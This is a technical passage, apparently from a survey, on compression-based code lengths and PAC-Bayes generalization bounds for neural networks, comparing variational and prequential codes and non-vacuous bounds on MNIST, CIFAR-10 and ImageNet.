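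Their initial weights came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. Under a zero-mean prior with $\lambda=e^{-6}$, a weight left at its initial value adds an average of 0.25 nats to the KL divergence because of its distance from zero, or about 118,000 nats for 471,000 weights. Training could move the unneeded weights to zero, but not those whose initial values the trained network relies on. Centring the prior on the initial weights removes this contribution for every weight that stays at its initial value.

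Dziugaite and Roy centre the prior at the random starting weights because of the symmetry between hidden units. With a zero-mean prior, spreading the posterior over every ordering of 600 units could save at most $\ln600!\approx3{,}240$ nats, but the calculation is infeasible. Random starting weights already break the symmetry, and if training mostly preserves the initial ordering, a prior centred on them doesn't have to cover the other orderings. They report much better bounds with this prior than with a zero-mean one.

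### Learning the prior from data

Alice can also train the prior on some of her labelled examples and compute the bound on the rest. The prior is then independent of the examples in the bound, so the theorem applies unchanged. She can still train the posterior on all the examples, provided she measures its training error only on those she didn't use to train the prior.

Using examples to choose the prior leaves a smaller $n$ for the bound. In the earlier example with 10,000 examples, a training error of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 500 nats, the bound was 0.151. If Alice uses half the examples for the prior, the bound improves only if the KL divergence falls below about 245 nats. At 100 nats the bound would be 0.11.

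To decode the second half of the labels, Bob needs the first half so that he can train the same prior as Alice. Sending the first half with the uniform code takes 83 kbits for CIFAR-10. Alice can shorten the message by splitting the labels into many blocks and training on the earlier blocks each time, which approaches a prequential code.

Differential privacy lets her use all the examples for both purposes. A randomized procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The PAC-Bayes theorem already allows a prior that depends on the distribution of the data, just not on the sample. According to Dziugaite and Roy's *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), a prior that depends only weakly on each example should behave almost as if it depended on the distribution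 alone. Their theorem, as restated in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017), is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(q)\,\|\,e(q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln(2\sqrt n)+2\max\{\ln\frac3\delta,\;n\varepsilon^2\}}{n},$$

where $p$ may now depend on the training set.

With $n=55{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the privacy requirement barely loosens the bound for $\varepsilon$ up to $0.0086$. The last term is then 8.2 nats, compared with 3.0 for $\ln\frac1\delta$ in the ordinary theorem. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 1,100 nats, and the bound can't fall below about 2% even with no training errors and no KL divergence. At $\varepsilon=1$ this minimum rises to 86%. Collecting more data doesn't remove the penalty, because the term contributes $2\varepsilon^2$ after division by $n$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ does, however, limit how much the prior can depend on the training set.

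Dziugaite (2018), in *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, chooses the prior mean by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. The procedure only approaches a private one as it converges, but Dziugaite proves that this is enough for a valid bound. In practice, the procedure stops after a finite number of steps, so one has to assume that it has come close enough to a private one. The method also doesn't help with compression, because Bob can't compute a private prior without the labels.

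Dziugaite's thesis also analyzes Entropy-SGD, a training method by Chaudhari and colleagues that searches for wide regions of low loss. It shows that Entropy-SGD in effect uses the training data to optimize the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound. This violates the theorem's main condition, that the prior must not depend on the training data.

### Priors with several peaks

All the priors that Alice has fitted so far have a single peak for each weight. If a few weights need to be near 1 and the rest near 0, no single Gaussian describes them well. A fitted mixture of Gaussians, like the one in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment, can. The KL divergence from a mixture has no simple formula, so they minimized an upper bound. For one weight with mixture components $p_k$ in proportions $\pi_k$, it is

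$$-\ln\sum_k\pi_k\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_k)}.$$

They again ignored the cost of sending the mixture. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, by Peter Shaw and colleagues, includes it. If $L_{\text{prior}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the fitted prior, the total code length is

$$L_{\text{prior}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\right].$$

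Shaw and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a prior with two peaks using a weight whose sign has to convey one random bit. If the peaks are narrow and equal in size, at $-1$ and $1$, Alice needs exactly one bit to pick one of them. With a standard Gaussian prior, the best posterior with a 1% chance of the wrong sign needs 1.3 bits, and reducing that chance to one in a million raises this to 2.3 bits. The difference is small for one weight, but any message that Alice stores in many weights becomes longer by the same factor.

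That multiplication matters for their main theorem, which concerns Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The theorem compares a network's code length with the shortest computer program that does the same job. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a constant, no other computable way of describing objects gives shorter descriptions. Shaw and colleagues prove that, with independent Gaussian mixtures as prior and posterior, the minimum code length satisfies

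$$L\le\min_z\left[\,|z|-\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2p_z(y_i\mid x_i)\right]+C.$$

Here $z$ is any program that finishes within given limits on time and memory, $|z|$ is its length in bits, and $p_z$ is the model it computes. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the data or on those limits. Therefore, as the limits grow, the code does at least as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant. Shaw and colleagues call such a family of codes asymptotically optimal.

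The proof constructs a Transformer that runs programs:

1. A fixed set of weights forms an interpreter, which simulates one step of a simple computer in each layer. All layers share the same weights, so a longer running time doesn't require more of them.
2. The program is stored in extra input vectors placed before the actual input. Each program bit is a weight of $-1$ or $1$, and under the two-peaked prior it costs one bit.
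3. Unused program positions keep the prior as their posterior, so they cost nothing.
4. All program positions share the same few prior parameters, so describing the prior takes a fixed number of bits however much memory the network has.

With a single Gaussian prior, the first term becomes a multiple of $|z|$, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also doesn't cover a diagonal Gaussian posterior, because the unused positions need a posterior with two peaks. Alice could instead tell Bob how many positions the program uses, which adds only the logarithm of the memory limit.

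Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives little information about networks of practical size. The constant includes the interpreter's weights, and the proof does not show that it is smaller than the 199 kbits of the uniform code for MNIST. The guarantee also applies to the shortest code that exists, which training may not find.

They tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained 42-layer Transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. For comparison, they wrote a short program by hand that solves the task and compiled it into Transformer weights. The compiled Transformer reads one digit per layer and flips a stored bit whenever the digit is a one.

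| Starting weights and objective | KL divergence (bits) | Cost of labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, log loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random, variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built, variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified the training strings perfectly. The hand-built solution clearly scores best on the objective and is the only one that works on longer strings. But training from random weights ended with a code 28 times as long as the uniform code, which needs 100,000 bits for these labels. A network that ignored its input would have given a far shorter code. Replacing the Adam optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent left the KL divergence at 2.4 million bits and raised the number of bits needed to encode the labels to 158,000.

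To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a network with only 148 weights to copy four binary digits. The hand-built solution needs three distinct weight values, and a network started from it had a code length of 98.7 bits. From random weights, the best result across five coefficients for the KL divergence was 337 bits. The fitted prior had merged into a single broad peak, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. They consider this a possible cause of the failure. This explanation is plausible because random initial weights form a single cluster, and little pushes overlapping mixture components apart.

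These figures exclude $L_{\text{prior}}$, although the definition includes it. The small network's prior has three components and therefore eight free numbers. At 32 bits each, they would take 256 bits, more than twice the reported code length of the hand-built solution. The omission doesn't affect the comparison between the two starting points, since both use a prior of the same size, but it makes the short code look more impressive than it is.

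Blier and Ollivier doubted that the prior was a main reason for their long variational codes, because Gaussian priors of various widths and one other kind of prior gave similar results. They did not test a fitted mixture with narrow peaks. The parity experiment suggests that such a prior can allow a much shorter code, but that switching to it would have helped them only if training could find the solutions to which it assigns high probability.

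## Code lengths measured on image labels

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier measured the variational code on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to find out whether networks that predict well also compress well. They tested fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and networks based on LeNet, an early digit classifier. The LeNet-based networks had two convolutional layers, which slide 6 and 16 small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers.

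For each data set, the network and settings with the shortest code were selected, regardless of test accuracy. The selected network was then tested as a stochastic network, with weights drawn from the posterior. The MNIST labels took 22 to 24 kbits, roughly an eighth of the 199 kbits required by the uniform code. The CIFAR-10 labels took 89.0 kbits, a little over half of the uniform code's 166 kbits.

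The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's results table and text differ. For MNIST, the table gives a code length of 22.2 kbits and a test accuracy of 98.2%, while the text gives 24.1 kbits and 95.5%. For CIFAR-10, both give 89.0 kbits, but the accuracy is 66.5% in the table and 61.6% in the text. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings still contains both sets of numbers.

A preprint under another title, *Do Deep Learning Models Have Too Many Parameters?* (2018), suggests an explanation. It has the two lower accuracies throughout, and its MNIST code lengths are 23.9 kbits in the table and 24.1 in the text. The best compressors are fully connected networks according to its text, but LeNet-like networks according to the text of the NeurIPS version. Blier and Ollivier probably put new results in the table and left the old ones in the text. If so, 22.2 kbits and 98.2% are the later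 figures, although it would be odd for the CIFAR-10 code length to stay at exactly 89.0 kbits while the accuracy changed.

With either set of numbers, the networks compressed the labels even though they had more weights than there were labels. The fully connected network has about 269,000 weights on MNIST and 855,000 on CIFAR-10, including biases, so the whole message, labels included, takes about 0.1 bits per weight.

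Choosing networks by code length favoured small ones with poor test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified at most two thirds of the test images correctly, while a larger network trained in the usual way reached 93.3%. Drawing random weights at test time explains some of the low accuracy, but Blier and Ollivier remark that using the posterior mean helps only slightly. A different code showed that the networks with the best predictions can also compress the labels.

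### Sending the labels in blocks

The prequential code ("predictive sequential") avoids sending weights by having Bob train the network himself.

1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure, a random seed and a list of block sizes.
2. Alice sends the first few labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train the network on those labels and get identical weights.
4. Alice codes the next block of labels with the network's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
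5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat steps 4 and 5 until no labels are left.

For MNIST, Blier and Ollivier retrained after 8 labels, then 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768. For CIFAR-10 they started at 10 and ended at 40,960, so a network trained on 40,960 images predicted the last 9,040 labels. If $t_s$ is the number of labels sent before the $s$-th training run and $\theta_s$ the weights it produces, the code length is

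$$L_{\text{preq}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_s),$$

with $t_S=n$.

Each prediction uses only labels that Bob already has, so multiplying the predictions gives a probability distribution over whole label sequences. The code therefore satisfies the Kraft inequality without needing to recover random bits. However, Bob must repeat the training exactly, because with slightly different weights he would start to decode labels wrongly.

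A coin shows how this code pays for the model. Suppose Alice predicts heads with probability $(k+1)/(m+2)$ after $k$ heads in $m$ tosses, and the coin lands heads eight times in a row. The probabilities multiply to

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac89=\frac19,$$

so the eight tosses take $\log_29\approx3.2$ bits. Had Bob known from the start that the coin always lands heads, they would have taken none. The 3.2 bits are the price of learning which coin it is, and most of it falls on the first few tosses. Likewise, a network predicts the first labels badly, and the extra bits they need take the place of a description of the weights.

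The regret is the difference between $L_{\text{preq}}$ and the log loss of the final network on the same labels. Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information that the trained weights contain about the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and the network's final loss. The regret probably overstates the information in the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) finds that this kind of estimate is typically several times larger than the length of an explicit code for the model, in which teacher networks guide the training of a student.

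### The two codes compared

Blier and Ollivier report these results for both codes. For the variational code, the first accuracy is from their table and the one in brackets is from their text.

| Labels and code | Code length (kbits) | Bits per label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform | 199 | 3.32 | 10% |
| MNIST, variational | 22.2 (24.1) | 0.37 (0.40) | 98.2% (95.5%) |
| MNIST, prequential | 4.10 | 0.07 | 99.5% |
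| CIFAR-10, uniform | 166 | 3.32 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 89.0 | 1.78 | 66.5% (61.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, prequential | 45.3 | 0.91 | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, prequential with switching | 34.6 | 0.69 | 93.3% |

Switching helps because large networks make overconfident mistakes when they have seen only a few examples. The best CIFAR-10 network did worse than the uniform code until it had about 1,000 labels to train on, and its total code length did not fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000 labels. With switching, Alice can choose a different network for each block, beginning with the uniform code or a small network and moving to the large one later. This saved 10.7 kbits, and encoding the choices took a negligible number of bits. Keeping one network and choosing only how long to train it before each block worked almost as well, at 34.9 kbits.

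Very few label sequences can have a short code, so a code length of 4.10 kbits is strong evidence that the MNIST labels are highly predictable from the images. Blier and Ollivier also use code length to estimate the mutual information between inputs and labels, because no code can on average save more bits than the inputs provide about the labels. If the ten digits are equally common, an MNIST image provides about 3.25 of the 3.32 bits in its label.

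A long code is much weaker evidence, since it may only mean that Alice chose a poor code. The variational code for the MNIST labels is more than five times as long as the prequential code for the same labels. The parity experiment in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* is a more extreme case: a short variational code existed, but training failed to find it.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the code, because the networks differ. The prequential results come from networks with 8 convolutional layers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier trained these with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and on CIFAR-10 also with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. The variational results come from much smaller networks trained without dropout or data augmentation. Training methods alone affected code length, since the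 same 13-layer network gave a longer prequential code without data augmentation and batch normalization, which rescales activations. A direct comparison would need both codes on the same architecture. Blier and Ollivier left the reason for the gap open.

On MNIST, even Gaussian weights can probably give a code shorter than 22 kbits. Havasi and colleagues coded samples from a Gaussian posterior and stored a LeNet classifier with a test error of 0.96% in 1.52 kB, or about 12.2 kbits. They did not report the code length of the labels, but the total would be under 22.2 kbits if the labels took less than 0.17 bits each, which is plausible at that error rate. Their method improves on a plain diagonal Gaussian by fitting a prior variance for each layer, making some weights share values, and retraining the remaining weights after fixing each block. On CIFAR-10 the same method needed 135 kB for a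 large network with a 10.0% test error, which is 6.5 times the length of the uniform code for the labels.

### Shorter prequential codes

Retraining from scratch for every block is slow, and the network stays out of date until the next retraining. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, instead updated the network continuously. They added the code length of each small batch of labels to the total, then trained on that batch together with replayed earlier examples. Before training on each batch, they also used it to adjust a single number that controls how confident the predictions are.

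Their shortest codes, converted here from nats, are these.

| Data set | Uniform code (kbits) | Prequential code (kbits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 31.9 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 332 | 126 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 12,800 | 2,780 | 0.22 |

The CIFAR-10 code length from Bornschein and colleagues is 30% shorter than the Blier and Ollivier result they compare it with, 45.3 kbits. It is only 8% shorter than the 34.6 kbits that Blier and Ollivier reached by switching.

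Small networks had no advantage here. On CIFAR-100, narrowing the network lengthened the code from the first labels onwards, and on ImageNet a 101-layer network benefited from its extra depth from the start. The 2018 experiments therefore favored small networks because of the variational code, and measuring compression does not favor them in general.

Bornschein and colleagues also found a case where code length distinguishes between models with similar test accuracy. They overlaid three MNIST digits as the red, green and blue channels of one image, and the label was always the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that received all three channels predicted about as well as one that received only red. But the red-only network encoded the labels in about 430 fewer bits, because the others took longer to learn which channels to ignore. Nearly all of the difference arose in the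 first 2,000 labels.

The prequential code length excludes the description of the learning algorithm. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) lists what this description covers, including the architecture, the optimizer, its settings and the data augmentation, and suggests the length of the source code as an upper limit. For MNIST, the omitted description could be longer than the code itself, since 4.10 kbits is 512 bytes, less than a typical training script. Alice and Bob can agree on the script beforehand without counting its length if nobody adapted it to these labels. But researchers had spent years refining such networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the design may already reflect some information about the labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) accordingly treats the prequential length as the information in a data set relative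 to a particular learning algorithm.

### Variational codes in language probing

The variational code did far better on a different task, probing language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a word from a model's internal activations, and researchers often use one to find out what the model represents. A probe's accuracy can be misleading because a large enough probe can memorize the answers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured the code length of the answers, using both codes.

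One experiment trained a probe to predict parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, on about 950,000 words of text. In a control task, each distinct word had a random tag, which a probe can only memorize. The code lengths for the first two layers are in kbits.

| ELMo layer and tags | Accuracy | Variational | Prequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
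| Layer 0, random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| Layer 1, real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| Layer 1, random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |

In layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but by both code lengths the random tags were harder to learn. For this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly at eight of the ten probe sizes, and code length at none. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

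The variational code was 6 to 15% shorter than the prequential one throughout this experiment. In a second experiment with seven language tasks, the lengths of the two codes differed by at most about 17% for every layer of trained ELMo that uses context. Voita and Titov call this agreement surprising given Blier and Ollivier's results, and speculate that the discrepancy came from a problem with the earlier variational method.

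Their own method differed from a Gaussian posterior with a single fixed Gaussian prior in using a prior that encourages sparsity, which let training remove whole units. For the real tags in layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35, while the random tags needed 272 and 260. The task was also easier to compress. ELMo had already done most of the processing, and the probe started with about two weights per label, compared with 17 for Blier and Ollivier's fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The experiments show that a variational code can compete with a prequential one, but they don't show which of these differences made it competitive.

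Researchers still use variational code lengths to compare models. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses them to infer which of two variables causes the other. A variational code length is an upper bound on the Bayesian code length, so a comparison between two models is reliable only if the gap between the bound and the Bayesian code length is similar for both models or small compared with the difference between the models' code lengths.

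### Regret and the generalization gap

Yang and colleagues returned to the prequential regret and asked whether it bounds a description length for the weights themselves. Their argument keeps the training images fixed. Imagine drawing the labels $y$ afresh from their true distribution $P$ and training again each time. This produces a joint distribution $T$ over labels and trained weights $\theta$. Yang and colleagues assume that

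$$p(y\mid\theta)\ge T(y\mid\theta),$$

where $p(y\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the trained network gives to all its training labels. The right-hand side is the probability that those labels, and not some others, led to the weights $\theta$. By Bayes' rule, $T(y\mid\theta)/P(y)=T(\theta\mid y)/T(\theta)$, so the regret satisfies

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p_{\text{preq}}(y)}\ge\log_2\frac{T(\theta\mid y)}{T(\theta)}+\log_2\frac{P(y)}{p_{\text{preq}}(y)}.$$

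The last term averages to a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The term before it averages to the mutual information between labels and weights, which is the net length of the weights in a bits-back code with $T(\theta)$, the best possible prior. The expected regret is therefore at least that length. Nobody can compute $T(\theta)$ for a real network, so Alice can't use it as her prior.

The assumption fails if the network underfits its labels, or if it memorizes them so thoroughly that they can be recovered from the weights. Yang and colleagues can't check it directly. They also assume that the regret is never negative and, for their bounds on test error, that the weights have finite precision.

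The description length in the theorem may be small because of the data rather than the network. The weights can't contain more information about the labels than the labels add once the images are known. If almost every photograph has only one reasonable label, the labels add close to zero information, however complicated the network is.

Yang and colleagues also turn the regret into a bound on the errors in a fixed test set, when the training and test sets come from a random split. For training with a fixed seed, the bound excludes outcomes whose probability under the random split is below a threshold. In the worst case, the network gets all $n$ training examples right and all $m$ test examples wrong. A random split puts all $m$ errors in the test set with probability $1/\binom{n+m}{m}$. The threshold is at most $\delta/2$ times this probability, because the proof adds a term for describing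 the split. The bound therefore never excludes even the worst case, and the same term makes the version for random training vacuous too.

The main evidence is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and seed. They left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on test and training data, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in error rate. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with the two measures. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlations with regret were also above 0.9, apart from three outliers, which had negative regret and had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

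These correlations are high partly by construction. The regret per label is the average loss on labels the network had not yet seen, minus the final training loss. The generalization gap in log loss is the test loss minus the same training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the last block held about an eighth of the labels, and a network trained on the rest predicted them much as it would predict a test set. The regret needs no separate test data, but it would follow the generalization gap closely even if it were unrelated to the description length of the weights.

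## Test-error bounds computed for trained networks

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with only two hidden units. One task had 100 synthetic training examples with 25 inputs each, of which a single input depended on the label. The other was ADULT, a standard data set of census records, with 200 training examples. They set the posterior variances by a sensitivity test:

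1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Take each weight in turn, hold the others fixed, and search for the noise variance that lowers training accuracy by a set amount. This was 5 percentage points on the synthetic task and 1 point on ADULT.
3. Noise in all the weights at once does more damage, so multiply every variance by one common factor that brings the total loss of accuracy back to the set amount.
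4. Estimate the training error of the resulting stochastic network by repeated sampling, and put it into the theorem along with the KL divergence.

On the synthetic task, the KL divergence and the logarithmic terms together stayed below 100 nats, so 100 examples were enough. An older kind of bound, computed from the sizes of the ordinary network's weights, was 100 to 1,000 times larger and therefore vacuous. On ADULT, the noise raised the test error by only about half a point.

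Langford and Caruana also asked whether the bound could show when to stop training. The bound was a rough guide at best, because it was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks, while the test error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

The second step fails in a large network, where changing a single weight rarely has a measurable effect, and the third step doesn't fix this. On 55,000 training images, a drop in accuracy of one percentage point means 550 new mistakes.

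Suppose 1,000 weights feed into one sum, and predictions change only when the sum moves by more than 10. Each weight can then move by 10 if the others stay fixed. If all the weights have noise of that size, the sum typically moves by 316, so the common factor has to shrink the noise about 32-fold. It also shrinks the noise on weights that have no effect. For each of these whose posterior previously equalled its prior, the shrinkage adds about 3 nats to the KL divergence without any benefit.

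### Six networks on two-class MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy trained six fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images for 20 passes, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Instead of using the sensitivity test, they then started from the trained weights and minimized the square-root form of the bound over the means, the variances and $\lambda$ with 200,000 steps of gradient descent. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

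| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary | Training error, stochastic | Test error, stochastic | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
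| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |

Each bound holds with probability 0.965. The first one is easy to rebuild from its parts. The term $\ln\frac n\delta$ is 14.6 nats with $\delta=0.025$, and the grid of prior variances adds about 12.3, so the right-hand side of the theorem is

$$\frac{5{,}144+27}{54{,}999}\approx0.094.$$

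The largest $v$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,v)\le0.094$ is 0.161, which matches the table. The square-root form would have given 0.245.

Nearly all of the gap between 0.034 and 0.161 comes from the KL divergence. If the divergence were zero, the same calculation would give 0.033. To guarantee an error of at most 5%, Dziugaite and Roy would have needed a KL divergence of about 300 nats instead of 5,144.

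As a code length, though, 5,144 nats is small. It equals 7.4 kbits, or 0.016 bits per weight, while the uniform code for these two-class labels takes 55 kbits. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence is only 48% higher.

Bounds that depend only on the architecture are far looser. They typically use the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a network can label in every possible way by changing its weights. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these six networks range from 26 million to 187 million, while there are only 55,000 training examples. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a bound based on the sizes of the weights, but it became vacuous during the first pass through the data. Their own procedure correctly gave a vacuous bound on random labels.

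A test set is the better choice for measuring the error rate alone. With 10,000 test images, the upper limit on the true error is only about 0.005 above the observed error. The PAC-Bayes bound is interesting because it is computed from the training data alone, so a low value means that measurable properties of the trained network and nearby weight settings are enough to guarantee some generalization.

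### Compressing the network first

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) computed a bound for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images and is a much harder problem than two-class MNIST. Before computing the bound, they used existing compression tools to prune most of the weights and round the rest to a short list of shared values called a codebook.

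The prior gives each compressed network a probability that halves with every extra bit in its file. The KL divergence for a single network is then its file size in nats, plus about 50 nats to specify the file's length.

They then added independent Gaussian noise to the weights that survived pruning. The matching prior is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the codebook values. Making the weights less precise again reduces the KL divergence.

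| Data and network | Compressed size | Saved by noise | Effective size | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 8.1 KiB | 1.88 KiB | 6.23 KiB | 46% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 452 KiB | 102 KiB | 350 KiB | 96.5% |

The Gaussian noise therefore saved a little under a quarter of the file size. Its effect on the bound follows from inverting $\mathrm{kl}$ with and without the saving. For a network that makes no training errors, and ignoring the small logarithmic terms, the inverted bound is

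$$1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}/n}.$$

On MNIST this gives a bound of 54% without the noise and 45% with it, close to the reported 46%. On ImageNet, where the stochastic network got 35% of its training images wrong, the bound would have been about 98.3% without the noise. Zhou and colleagues also got a bound of 98.6% for a different network, SqueezeNet, using only the size of its published compressed file. Random guessing has an error of 99.9%, so compression alone was enough for a non-vacuous bound, and the noise tightened it.

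A bound of 96.5% has no practical use when the network's validation error is around 40%. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the bound would become sharp if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error could be compressed to 30 KiB. The theorem would then guarantee an error of at most about 32%.

### Priors trained on part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) reported the lowest early bounds for diagonal Gaussians in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. Like Dziugaite and Roy, they trained the means and variances on a PAC-Bayes objective, but one of their new objectives is tighter than the square-root form when the loss is small. They also compared priors centred on the random initial weights with priors centred on the weights of a network trained in the ordinary way on part of the data.

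For a small convolutional network on ten-class MNIST, the results were very different:

- With the prior at the random initial weights, the KL divergence was about 6,200 nats. The stochastic network had a test error of 5.1% and a bound of 21.7%.
- With a prior trained on half of the images, the KL divergence was about 3 nats. The test error was 1.04% and the bound 1.55%.

On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights and a prior trained on 70% of the images had a test error of 14.8% and a bound of 16.7%. Its KL divergence was again only about 4 or 5 nats.

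Such a small KL divergence means that the posterior is almost the same as the prior. The CIFAR-10 prior mean already had a test error of 14.9%, so nearly all the learning took place before the part of training that the bound covers. A simpler approach would be to test that network directly on the 15,000 images set aside, without using Gaussians. If it also misclassified 14.9% of them, the ordinary bound for a network chosen in advance would guarantee an error of at most 15.6%, with probability 0.95. The same calculation for MNIST gives 1.2%. Both are lower than the PAC-Bayes bounds, and they apply to a single fixed network.

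Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) make a general form of this objection in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. A bound with a learned prior constrains only the step from the prior to the posterior. When that step shrinks to nothing, the bound becomes a test on held-out data. The guarantee is still valid, but this means that almost none of the fall from 21.7% to 1.55% comes from using Gaussian weights.

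The 21.7% bound depends on the weights being noisy, but their exact distribution matters less. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the bound was 24.3% with the random-weight prior and 1.55% with the learned one.

The same experiments show that the KL term limits accuracy. With the random-weight prior, reducing the term's influence during training lowered the test error from 5.1% to 3.1% but raised the bound from 21.7% to 28.2%.

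Later work on this approach has mostly improved the optimization. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) use implicit differentiation so that a PAC-Bayes bound can be part of the training objective. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks, overlooking the 16.7% bound from five years earlier.

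### Short codes without Gaussian noise

Lotfi and colleagues got better bounds than the Gaussian methods, without a learned prior, by dropping the noise altogether. They confined training to a random low-dimensional slice of weight space, as in the earlier MNIST experiment with 290 free numbers:

$$\theta=w_0+Pz,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ holds the few numbers that training adjusts. They then rounded the entries of $z$ to a handful of learned values and gave common values shorter codewords. As in the simple version of the bound from Zhou and colleagues, the KL divergence is essentially the length of the resulting file.

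For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the file shrank from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB and the bound fell from 46% to 11.6%. The smaller file contributes 0.036 nats per training image, which would guarantee a test error of at most about 3.6% if the network made no training errors. The 11.6% bound therefore implies that the compressed network misclassified about 4% of its training images, so errors introduced by compression account for a large part of the remaining gap.

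The table lists the bounds on ten-class MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 entries for Zhou and colleagues and for the random-weight prior come from the comparison by Lotfi and colleagues.

| Method | Gaussian weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Noise on compressed weights | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, random-weight prior | Yes | 21.7% | 90.0% | – |
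| Lotfi and colleagues, prior without data | No | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, learned prior | Yes | 1.55% | 16.7% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues, learned prior | No | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

The text of the 2022 paper gives 94.1% instead of 93.5% for ImageNet without a learned prior. Among priors that use no data, short codes give clearly tighter bounds here than diagonal Gaussians, although the networks also differ. With learned priors, the two approaches give nearly equal bounds, as expected if both mostly measure held-out error.

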